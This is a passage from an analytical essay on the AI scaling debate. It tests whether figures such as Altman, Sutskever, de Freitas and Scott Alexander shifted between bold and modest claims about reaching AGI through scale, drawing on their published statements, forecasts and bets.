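Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a more consistent record on the need for new ideas, and some of the evidence comes from a critic. Branwen complained in 2020 that DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way people at OpenAI did, and he thought its piecemeal approach would take another decade or two. Because he was criticizing DeepMind, he had no reason to make it look far-sighted.

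In a 2026 podcast interview quoted by Transformer, Hassabis said that existing techniques might "just scale up" to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, so he considered the scale-plus-ideas claim about as likely as something near the scale-alone claim. If Branwen described Hassabis's laboratory correctly, Hassabis has moved towards the bolder scale-alone claim over six years, whereas in a motte-and-bailey he would have started with that claim and retreated from it.

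In January 2025, when enthusiasm about OpenAI was at its height, Branwen speculated that the company might have passed a threshold beyond which its next reasoning models could automate AI research and "finish off the rest". That week, according to Fortune (2025), Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, complained on X of "vague AI hype" and wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Brown was still optimistic about scaling. He called the company's reasoning model o1 a new scaling paradigm and thought that OpenAI was still early in exploiting it.

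Brown seems to have believed for some years that scaling needed an idea it didn't yet have. According to a machine-made summary of one of his podcast interviews, on TubeGraph, he recalled doubting in late 2021 that AGI would arrive within a decade, because nobody had a general method of letting models use more computing power when they answer. He expected the problem to take at least ten years, but researchers largely solved it in two or three. If the summary is accurate, Brown grew more optimistic because researchers found such a method, as we would expect if he believed progress required both scale and new ideas. But he was describing his earlier views after the fact, so the interview deserves less weight than his post.

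Transformer reports a common view among leading researchers that, in the near term, more data and computing power will keep making the best models more powerful. This is the capability claim, and researchers disagree mainly about stronger claims. Even the companies most committed to scaling are looking for alternatives. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

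### Alexander's argument from new paradigms

Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that one's forecast should change surprisingly little if the sceptics are right that language models will never become AGI. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, but rejects the common inference that it is therefore too far off to worry about.

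He begins by asking how new the paradigm would have to be. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer from 2017. Human-feedback training followed in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He thinks AGI will probably build on some of these methods, since the brain is itself a neural network. LeCun, who rejects language models, also thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning. The missing advance might therefore be about as large as the transformer, or at worst about as large as deep learning.

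To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a given time should last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. For deep learning the figure is sixteen. These are middle estimates, and he gives a 25% chance of the smaller advance within three years and of the larger one within five. He doesn't show the calculation, but the simplest formula with the same middle estimates reproduces his figures. If the last such advance came a years ago, then

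chance of another within t years = t / (a + t)

For the transformer, the chance that the wait will end within three years is 3 / (9 + 3) = 25%. For deep learning, the chance within five years is 5 / (16 + 5), or about 24%. The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years in the first case and 48 in the second, which partly supports Alexander's opponents. Each estimate rests on a single interval. Alexander anticipates the objection that easy discoveries come first and later ones take longer. He answers that growing numbers of researchers have usually offset this, and that AI will soon add to those numbers.

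Alexander also expects a new paradigm to catch up fast. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computing power.

His second argument, which bears more directly on the dispute, is that new paradigms have let scaling continue in the past when the old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to invest in anything else yet. If that improvement stops, he expects companies to spend a few months testing the proposals they already have, find one that works, and continue from where language models left off at about the same rate. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can follow it all the way.

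The proposals exist. Transformer describes a group of new companies with more than a billion dollars each, among them LeCun's AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind. But the "few months" look optimistic. LeCun's company is working on world models, systems that learn how the world behaves by observing it. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, another company in that field, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. World models need far more data than they have, and it is harder to get than text, so some start-ups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they do household chores. A company with all the computing power it needs could still wait years for the data.

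One commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed to an argument that a system that began by imitating people cannot become a continual learner through reinforcement learning, because developers must train it for that from the start. If so, a new paradigm might not build on language models. Another reader suspected that cost and practicality hold back continual learning more than any technical limit does.

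Some advocates expect AI to supply the new paradigm. As Patel describes their view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, current methods will produce a superhuman AI researcher, and a million copies of it will then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. He finds this "super implausible", because the automated researcher would lack the basic learning abilities of a child and yet have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. This view is hard to place among the four claims because its supporters agree that AGI needs another fundamental idea but don't think people need to come up with it. For an investor choosing between laboratories and data centres, it is practically the same as the scale-alone claim.

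Alexander's essay is weak evidence of what advocates always thought, because he wrote it in 2026, after years of criticism. He does distinguish the two claims, though, openly setting the bolder one aside and arguing that the forecast holds without it. A stall of several years, with large companies trying everything available, would count heavily against the forecast. So the forecast can fail, although a critic might complain that it can't because it holds whether or not language models reach AGI.

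### Many speakers, one opponent

These advocates don't all share one view, so another reply is that critics take the bold claim from one person and the retreat from another, then treat both as one opponent's position. This could happen with statements from OpenAI alone. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no further breakthrough is necessary. Greg Brockman, the company's president, sees a "line of sight" to AGI from its reasoning models, as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI*. If a critic attributed both McGrew's statement and Brown's remark about unsolved research problems to "OpenAI", the company would seem to have retreated.

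DeepMind is an even better example because outsiders have attributed opposite views to it. In 2020, Branwen thought DeepMind put too little faith in scale, while the later paper on cooperating agents described it as believing that scaling a single model is enough. De Freitas, Marcus's strongest example of the bold claim, was also working there, but none of this shows that Hassabis agreed with him.

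Journalists often treat different people as if they held a single view. In an article about a survey that advocates and critics can both cite in their favor, TechSpot wrote that "major tech players" had spent years betting that simply adding computing power would lead to AGI. The article did not name the players or quote any of them.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Of its respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About two thirds of the survey's 475 respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and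 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. The report warns about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

The question was about "current AI approaches", which include more than language models, but several outlets narrowed it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about scaling up large language models, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline. Respondents who doubt that all current approaches together will scale to AGI presumably doubt it of language models too, so the headlines aren't far wrong about this group, but they present a question about the whole field as one about language models alone.

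Advocates can say that the survey supports them, since most researchers evidently don't hold the scale-alone claim, but this support is weaker than it looks because few respondents worked in industry, where critics say the bold claim is found. Respondents also seem to have leaned towards the critics' side of an older argument about symbolic AI, the tradition Marcus defends. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI. Critics can't treat the 76% as a vote against the advocates either, because the question doesn't separate the scale-plus-ideas claim from the view that scaling is a dead end. Someone who believes that scaling and one more breakthrough will produce AGI in five years could also answer that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it.

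Critics have a serious answer to the many-speakers reply. An organisation can profit from a bold claim that its researchers don't hold. Fortune (2025) notes that company leaders' predictions of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. When someone calls a company reckless, it can point to its researchers' sensible remarks about unsolved problems, even if those researchers never repeat the predictions. Shackel worried about this kind of cover from respectable colleagues.

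Branwen's essay, which is sympathetic to OpenAI but does not speak for it, offers some support for this. He described OpenAI in 2020 as making a start-up's bet on a secret truth, that "the scaling hypothesis is true!", and said it had changed its corporate form because it lacked the money to scale. In his account, each success would attract funding for more computing power, which would lead to further success. He thus saw the bold claim and the fundraising as parts of one plan three years before the spending became enormous.

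Predicting when AGI will arrive is also different from claiming that scale alone will produce it. Amodei has said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, which gives investors a reason to hurry but doesn't specify the method. His own spending is more restrained than that prediction might suggest. When Patel asked why Anthropic doesn't buy more computing power, Amodei answered that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, according to Fortune (2026). He could be nearly certain about the technology and still unsure which year the revenue will come, so his restraint doesn't necessarily mean he doubts his forecasts.

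Brown's post comes closest to passing the test that one LessWrong reader proposed, which is whether a moderate will publicly tell their own side that the bold claim is false. He wrote it under his own name while working for the company that benefited from the excitement. But he didn't say who was responsible for the hype, and because he was answering rumours of a secret breakthrough, he didn't need to say whether scale alone would be enough.

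## The 2022 exchange between de Freitas, Marcus and Alexander

Nando de Freitas wrote "all about scale now" at the start of a short Twitter thread on 14 May 2022. The post is the best-known candidate for a plain statement of the scale-alone claim by someone building the models. Critics usually quote only part of the thread. Marcus replied that month, and in June he argued over the same question with Scott Alexander, who put a probability on each version of it.

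### The whole thread

DeepMind had just presented Gato, a single model that could do 604 different tasks, such as playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. De Freitas was one of its authors. A writer for The Next Web argued that Gato was not a step towards AGI, comparing it to a console that stores 600 games rather than one game that can be played in 600 ways. De Freitas was replying to him, and The Next Web (2022) then printed the reply in full.

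After writing "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", de Freitas listed eight things that developers had to work on. Only the first, making the models bigger, is plainly about size. He also wanted them to be safer, use computing power more efficiently and produce their output faster, and he called for "smarter memory", more modalities (kinds of input, such as images or sound) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The last item, "on/offline", presumably refers to learning both from live experience and from stored records.

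In the second post he wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" will deliver AGI, and that research on them "is needed". His example was S4, then a new kind of network layer for handling very long sequences, which he thought could give models greater memory. He said philosophy about symbols was unnecessary because big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them. He ended by saying that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was right, and that Sutton was too, except that the lesson was sweet, not bitter.

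In the thread as a whole, de Freitas makes the scale-plus-ideas claim. He predicts AGI, which goes beyond the capability claim, and his prediction depends on unfinished research. S4, one example of that research, works differently from the attention mechanism at the centre of Gato, so he was proposing more than enlarging what DeepMind had.

De Freitas's version of that claim is still very bold. He could name every problem he thought was left, and "The Game is Over" suggests that he expected the solutions to hold no surprises. A reader who doesn't count a better memory layer or better data as a fundamental idea can fairly group him with Branwen, who thought AGI required no undiscovered principle. On that reading, he made the scale-alone claim in substance, though he never said that size would be enough.

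### The version that circulated

Most people encountered a shortened version of the thread. Cuthbertson (2022), in *‘The Game is Over’*, reported it for the Independent nine days later, under a headline in which DeepMind itself "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". According to the article, de Freitas had said that Gato needed only to be scaled up to rival human intelligence, but he had not written that. The article also combined his two posts into one quotation, dropped the word "scaling" from "scaling challenges", and left out the sentence asking for research. It kept his list, so a careful reader could have noticed that two of the items, smarter memory and innovative data, don't fit the paraphrase.

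The same article contains evidence against its headline. The machine learning researcher Alex Dimakis had asked de Freitas how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person cannot tell the machine from a human, and de Freitas answered, "Far still."

Other outlets reported de Freitas's view more accurately. The Decoder printed the full list. MIT Technology Review, in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*, complained of breathless coverage and summarised his view as being that AGI is "mostly a question of scale", which is reasonable because it includes "mostly". Its reporter also asked two of his co-authors on Gato, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, whether the model was a step towards AGI, and neither would say. Kay compared such predictions to forecasting the stock market. Another DeepMind scientist, Murray Shanahan, wrote "Maybe scaling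 is enough. Maybe," but saw very little in Gato to suggest it, and was glad that the laboratory was working in several directions. The headline had therefore presented what de Freitas had labelled as his own opinion as a company announcement.

### Marcus's reply and his later retellings

Marcus read the thread more closely than the headline writers did. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he called the hypothesis "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but immediately conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas "knows full well" that nobody can just make the models bigger and hope for success. He also said that de Freitas might have been exaggerating to provoke people.

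Marcus mainly objected that nothing on de Freitas's list, except possibly "smarter memory", came from cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy, the fields he thought were needed to address the models' mistakes. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often got the arrangement wrong, and an earlier model did better on the same request. Marcus took this as a rebuttal of de Freitas's remark about symbols, since a network that manipulates symbols without difficulty should be able to follow a short description. He concluded that scaling hadn't worked yet, and described the idea that it still might as de Freitas's theory.

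The two men agreed that size was not enough. They disagreed about whether the missing work was engineering that people in the field already knew how to begin, or a rethink that borrowed from the study of the human mind. The name "Scaling-Uber-Alles" obscures this large disagreement. Later in the essay, Marcus lost sight of his own concession and called the rest of the thread "a pure statement of scaling-über-alles".

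Marcus leaves the concession out of his retellings. Later in 2022, he summarized de Freitas as arguing that AI needs no paradigm shift, only more data, more efficiencies and bigger servers. This summary includes about three of de Freitas's eight items and omits memory, modalities and the call for research. By December 2025, Marcus was describing the target of that first essay as the notion that simply scaling language models would produce AGI, though Gato was not purely a language model.

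Marcus also wrote in the later 2022 post that he had pointed out many problems and "de Freitas never replied". De Freitas answered other people, including Dimakis, and told researchers who asked about safety that it was probably the biggest challenge they faced. He has since left DeepMind and was a vice president at Microsoft AI by January 2025, according to Microsoft AI's *Nando de Freitas* (2025).

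A motte-and-bailey requires a retreat to a more modest claim, so de Freitas's silence towards Marcus matters to the charge. De Freitas was already under challenge from The Next Web when he wrote his thread, and he responded with a bold slogan. When Marcus then challenged him, he did not defend even a modest claim. The closest he came to a retreat was "Far still", but that phrase described how far Gato had to go, not what would get it there. He could consistently believe that scale was the route and that the route was long. The second condition therefore fails, and without a retreat there could be no return to the bold claim.

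Whether the first condition is met depends on how substantial an idea must be to count as "fundamental", as with Branwen. The third condition gives critics the most support. By calling every item on the list a scaling challenge, de Freitas used one word for both a slogan about size and a programme of research, so defenders can answer objections to the slogan by pointing to the list. Berger and Luckmann did much the same with the title of their book. However, de Freitas put the qualification in the same post as the slogan, and it was mostly other people who separated them.

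### How the debate with Alexander began

Alexander had predicted that later versions of DALL-E would fix most of its flaws. As evidence he cited old lists of GPT's mistakes that Marcus had compiled with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on common sense. Alexander took six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version, which got four clearly right.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the answers had improved but saw no fundamental change. He argued that the newer models had been trained on more text but still had no model of the world. He also relayed a good criticism from Davis, who noticed that Alexander had retried only the questions the old version got wrong. Such a test can detect improvement but not decline. When Davis ran the full set, he found that some answers had improved and others had worsened, and that the overall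 gain was much smaller.

Marcus then offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 with more data, he and Davis would need no more than a day with it to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in his essay *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find plenty. The bet would have tested whether the next model would be free of such errors, and neither of them believed it would be.

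Alexander thought that Marcus was drawing too much from the failures. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. For the human brain he gave a figure of 100 trillion, which he called the irresponsible answer because nobody knows how to make the comparison. On those numbers,

GPT-2: 100 trillion / 1 billion = 100,000 times smaller than the brain
GPT-3: 100 trillion / 100 billion = 1,000 times smaller than the brain

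The first model could sort of reason and the second reasoned noticeably better, so Alexander did not see how anyone could conclude that a still larger model would never manage it. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old he knew, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child proves little, but Alexander used the result to argue that a person can make silly mistakes without lacking some special faculty for modelling the world. He suspected that what we call a world-model is the deepest level of the same pattern-matching that GPT-3 did at a shallower level, and that brains and networks both reach it as they grow.

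This is an argument against ruling out that scaling of this kind could work, and Alexander presented it that way. He wrote that he was "honestly close to 50-50" on whether it does. He also argued that even if it doesn't, a system that never thinks as people do may still be powerful and dangerous.

A critic looking for a motte-and-bailey could point to Alexander's use of "scaling hypothesis" for two different claims. He introduces "a version of the scaling hypothesis" as the capability claim, that GPT-like systems get better with scale, and notes that Marcus accepts it. Later, while discussing whether scale could take such systems to human-level reasoning, he writes that nothing so far "disproves the scaling hypothesis" and that much of the evidence supports it. The second claim is stronger, and if he had stopped there, he could have switched between the two.

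### The forecasts

Alexander finished with five forecasts. Marcus answered each of them in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, and put the probability that AI needs some paradigm shift at 90% and that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%. The table subtracts both figures from 100%, as Alexander later did, so that they can be compared directly with his.

| Alexander's forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
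|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 someone will release a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is significantly better than the best of 2022 | 97% | Basically agrees |
| Before 2030 such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Finds "deep-learning-based" too vague, since it also covers hybrids |
| When most people agree that something is AGI, it will be a descendant, in some important way, of the deep learning that produced GPT-3 | 90% | Finds "descendant" too soft |
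| The same, and it will involve no paradigm shift that centres on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems, though it may involve other shifts | 66% | 20% |
| It will involve no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the bare minimum for handling more than short strings of text | 40% | 10% |

In the last forecast, Alexander allowed that AGI could have sensors, actuators (parts that let it act on the world) and a larger attention window, which would let it take in more text at once. Otherwise, he expected that AGI would not differ from the systems of 2022 much more than those differed from the systems of 2015.

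The first forecast is the capability claim, and the fifth is closest to the scale-alone claim. The third and fourth roughly fit scale-plus-ideas, although neither mentions scale. The last three are also conditional on AGI arriving, so the 40% is the chance that AGI, once it exists, will turn out to have needed nothing fundamentally new, not the chance that scaling produces AGI by some date.

Each of the last three contains the one after it, so we can subtract them to see how Alexander divided up the possibilities:

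no further paradigm shift: 40%
some other shift, but not a neurosymbolic one: 66% − 40% = 26%
a neurosymbolic shift within deep learning: 90% − 66% = 24%
AGI that does not descend from deep learning: 100% − 90% = 10%

Although Alexander was arguing for scaling, he thus gave a 60% chance that AGI would involve another paradigm shift. Marcus compared his own 80% for symbol manipulation with "Alexander's 34%", which is the sum of the last two lines. Only 24 points of that are for the neurosymbolic shift that Alexander described. Unless the remaining 10 points also involve symbols, the two disagreed about symbol manipulation even more than Marcus thought.

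Marcus supported his estimates with BIG-bench, a very large collection of tests for language models released that week. Performance improved with scale on many of the tasks but not on some others, and Marcus highlighted a passage in which the 442 authors call for new approaches and not scale alone. He also pointed out that LeCun, with whom he often clashed, agreed that scale was unlikely to suffice.

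### Why separate odds expose a retreat

Someone who says only that "scaling works" can decide afterwards which claim they meant. Alexander gave up that option by putting a 40% probability on AGI from scale alone. If he said in 2030 that he had only ever expected the models to improve, anyone could point to that forecast. A critic would also be wrong to accuse him of promising AGI from scale alone, because he gave it less than even odds. Marcus basically agreed with Alexander's first forecast, so if Alexander retreated to it, he would be defending a claim that Marcus had already granted in writing.

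The odds also locate the disagreement. Suppose that a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives with no further paradigm shift. Alexander should value it at $40 and Marcus at $10, so both should be happy to trade it at $25:

Alexander, buying: 0.40 × $100 − $25 = $15 expected gain
Marcus, selling: $25 − 0.10 × $100 = $15 expected gain

No comparable trade exists on the first forecast, since both men thought it was nearly certain.

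Marcus did say that he was "on" for the fourth and fifth, treating them as bets, though Alexander had offered them only as things he believed. They never agreed on a stake or a judge. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander set their numbers side by side. He also changed a sentence that had Marcus saying GPT's failures "prove" that its approach is a dead end, after Marcus complained that he dealt in evidence, not proof. Alexander then ended the exchange, remarking that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

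A smaller bet from the same month shows how much those details matter. Alexander had bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly depict at least three of five awkward prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The generator had ten attempts at each prompt, and at least one picture had to be entirely correct. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls declaring victory after three months, when he thought Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. Readers objected, independent evaluators accepted only one, and he withdrew the claim. In June 2025 a version of ChatGPT succeeded on all five, and Branwen, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won.

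The fixed terms made it possible to identify a premature claim within weeks, which an argument about whether AI "understands" could not have done, but they did not settle the larger question. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong case on the specifics, but objected to the suggestion that AI had now mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Five prompts are a narrow test of that ability, and Alexander had also reported that the winning system still had trouble with a more complicated request.

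### What counts as a paradigm shift

The forecasts about AGI have no such terms, and their key words are loose. Marcus showed how loose "descendant" is by imagining an AGI that was half language model and half something like CYC, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge down as explicit rules. Supporters of GPT-3 could call this system its descendant and declare victory, while Marcus thought he could rightly claim a moral victory for symbols. Alexander's fourth forecast deals with part of this problem, since a symbolic half that people had deliberately added would count against him. It is less clear how to judge a model that learns during training to write and run ordinary computer code, because someone gave it the interpreter but it learned when to use it.

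"Paradigm shift" is even less clear, as the example of memory shows. De Freitas put smarter memory on his list of scaling challenges. According to Marcus, Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at nearly 100%, largely because GPT-3 had no external memory. Alexander did not count larger attention windows as a paradigm shift, though they serve some of the same purposes as external memory. One of Marcus's readers asked him whether a recent paper that attached an external memory to a transformer already counted as one. All of them wanted the models to remember more, and whether they counted as believers in scale depended on what they called that change.

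Marcus used the best definition of a paradigm shift he had seen, which came from Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, an Edinburgh researcher who had asked the field for falsifiable predictions. Miceli-Barone described the current way of building models, and anything outside that description would count as a shift. GPT-3 did not count because it was pretty much a bigger GPT-2. Marcus thought it would be a shift if the field began to use language models as only one component of a larger architecture that included, for example, a memory for explicit propositions. By that standard, Branwen was predicting a paradigm shift in 2020 when he expected engineers to build models like GPT-3 into larger systems, but he regarded this as the scaling hypothesis coming true.

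Alexander's "no further paradigm shifts" is a generous standard that might allow for an invention as important as the transformer. He allowed AGI to differ from the models of 2022 about as much as those differed from the models of 2015, and the transformer dates from 2017. In the 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, however, he uses the transformer as his standard example of a new paradigm. If AGI arrives after one more discovery of that size, a less scrupulous forecaster in his position could cite the 2022 wording to claim that his 40% forecast had come true, and the 2026 usage to claim that he had always allowed for a new paradigm. Alexander has made neither claim.

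Marcus left himself a similar way out. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had urged him to name tasks on which not only GPT-3 but even "GPT-10" would do poorly without any new ideas. Marcus replied, as he had to Miceli-Barone in May, that he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and tell us when to laugh.

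Marcus deserves credit for naming an ability and promising a public admission. But the promise applies only if GPT-10 is "just like GPT-3", bigger and with no extra bells and whistles. GPT-3 could not take in images, so a model that watches films has at least one extra. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. If such a model passed every part of the test, Marcus could correctly reply that it isn't the model he described. The bet he offered on GPT-4 had the same kind of condition. The condition is needed to test whether scale alone suffices, because otherwise the new parts might explain the success, but it also means that nobody is likely to run the test.

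### Whether Alexander retreated

Alexander does not meet the first condition, because he gave the scale-alone claim a probability of 40% and never asserted it. He listed the weaker claims alongside the bold one before anyone challenged him and gave each its own probability, which is close to the opposite of presenting them as a single view. In the body of the essay he uses "scaling hypothesis" in two senses, which is the kind of fault the charge describes, but the list at the end corrects this.

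Alexander's position became more confident in his later writing, if it changed at all. In the 2025 post about the image bet, he wrote that his position "has always been" that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding, only deeper and shallower patterns. In 2022 he had leaned toward that view but was far from sure that scaling would get a network to the deepest patterns. He therefore remembered himself as more confident than he had been, whereas someone covering a retreat would want to remember having been more cautious.

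In 2022 Alexander publicly told Marcus that he put 60% on a further paradigm shift. This is evidence that his 2026 argument, that the forecast survives even if AGI needs a new paradigm, was not a fallback he found after years of criticism. In *My AI Opinions*, in June 2026, he gave new odds for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for the later dates include the possibility that AI hits a wall and trouble with continual learning. These odds are for when AGI will arrive, not what it will require, so they don't show whether he still stands by the 40% from 2022.

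## What Altman and Sutskever said over time

Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI, and both have talked publicly about scaling for years, so we can check whether either made the bold claim, withdrew it and later made it again. Altman runs the company and raises its money. Sutskever was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that has not yet sold anything.

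### Altman's doubts in 2023

In April 2023 Altman said at an MIT event that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". He added that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. Meyer (2023), writing for Fortune, took him to mean that ever-bigger language models were not the future.

Altman was talking about parameter counts, however. As The Decoder reported, he compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Hardly anyone now cares about the clock speed of a phone's chip, though phone chips are much more powerful than older processors. A developer can likewise stop adding parameters and still use more computing power by training on more data, as Branwen had predicted in 2022. The remark is therefore consistent with the capability claim, and it has nothing to do with AGI.

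In Cambridge on 1 November 2023 (the date given in the Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way*), a student asked Altman whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. "I think we need another breakthrough," he replied, in a long answer printed in The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He compared language models to a hill whose peak was still pretty far away, and said OpenAI should keep climbing. But he didn't think that teaching a system to clone human behaviour and text would enable it to discover new physics, which he thought a superintelligence must be able to do. He said the missing abilities might emerge if developers pushed language models far enough, but he didn't expect it.

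Altman's answer is the scale-plus-ideas claim, though his is the company that critics most often accuse of believing in scale alone. Marcus paraphrased the answer as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and LeCun took it to mean that scaling was giving diminishing returns. Both versions leave out Altman's view that language models still had a lot of room to improve, though he thought they probably wouldn't reach AGI.

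### From "another breakthrough" to "we know how"

Altman sounded far more confident a year later, in November 2024, when he told the head of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, what OpenAI had believed at the beginning. Marcus quotes the passage with several cuts. The core beliefs were that deep learning works and gets better with scale, and it was a "religious level belief" that this would not stop. Marcus presents the passage as evidence of faith in scaling. It is, but the faith Altman describes is in the capability claim. The same month, amid reports that new models were disappointing their developers, Altman posted "there is no wall" on X, denying that progress had stopped without specifying where it would lead.

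In December Altman told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI could be built and the world would go on "in mostly the same way", with superintelligence still a long way off. The Verge contrasted this with OpenAI's charter, which it said had once described AGI as able to "automate the great majority of intellectual labor". The Verge had also heard that OpenAI planned to combine its language models and declare the result AGI.

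Altman made his boldest statement about method in January 2025, when he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted by Al-Sibai in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*). If you know how to build something, you presumably don't need to discover anything fundamental first, which is half of the scale-alone claim. The other half is that the method consists of enlarging what already exists, but Altman's sentence doesn't mention scale.

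He did discuss scale a month later, in a post called *Three Observations*. He wrote there that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If R stands for those resources, then a tenfold increase always adds the same amount:

log₁₀(10 × R) − log₁₀(R) = 1

The formula does not specify when a model becomes AGI. Altman also argued that each equal step in intelligence is worth much more than the last, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

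Altman said that AGI needed another breakthrough, and 14 months later he said that OpenAI knew how to build it, so the order of these statements doesn't fit a simple story of retreat. He may have had a good reason to change his mind, because OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and he may have thought that this was the breakthrough.

A less flattering explanation is that AGI had come to mean something easier to build. When the student in Cambridge asked about AGI, Altman answered with a test for superintelligence, the discovery of new physics. By the DealBook event he was treating the two as far apart, so he could say he knew how to build AGI without having found what he thought was missing in 2023. His phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" counts against this explanation, since it seems to rule out a lowered standard. But he didn't say which traditional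 understanding he meant, and the one The Verge attributed to the charter is hard to reconcile with a world that goes on mostly as before.

### Altman in February 2026

Altman came closest to a retreat in a February 2026 Forbes profile, quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He told the magazine that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he didn't think it needed a big one.

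On 14 February he spoke to more than a thousand student programmers at TreeHacks, a competition at Stanford. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told them that second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI, which puts its arrival at about mid-2028. He also said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Dubach quotes the full sentence in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

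In March, Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* presented this remark as an admission about AGI and a "significant retrenchment" from Altman's position in January 2025. But Altman had bet that a better architecture exists, not said that AGI depends on it. One of Marcus's readers, who had watched the whole talk, pointed out that Altman was answering a question about which neglected area of AI today resembles OpenAI in 2016. Altman had recommended searching for a new architecture partly because models were finally smart enough to help.

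On this reading, the remark is compatible with what he told Forbes, since a discovery as large as the transformer might be available and AGI might still arrive without it. The Forbes profile is better evidence for the retrenchment Marcus alleges, because someone who needs many medium-sized breakthroughs doesn't yet fully know how to build AGI.

### Sutskever's two ages

Sutskever was once more confident in prediction than Altman was. In March 2023, while still at OpenAI, he told Patel, "I challenge the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance." He argued that a smart enough predictor could work out what a person with great insight and ability would do, even if no such person existed. Eight months later, Altman told the Cambridge students almost the opposite, that cloning human text wouldn't be enough. Sutskever was denying that prediction is limited to human-level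 performance, which is a weaker claim than saying that a larger predictor is all we need.

In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery", with everyone looking for the next thing. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. Reuters also reported that he said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but this was the reporters' paraphrase, and readers argued about how closely it followed his words.

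Sutskever gave a much fuller account a year later, when Patel published a second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*. He now described roughly 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, which moved most of the 2010s from the age of scaling to the age of research. The labels are clearly loose, but both times he thought the field needed new ideas again.

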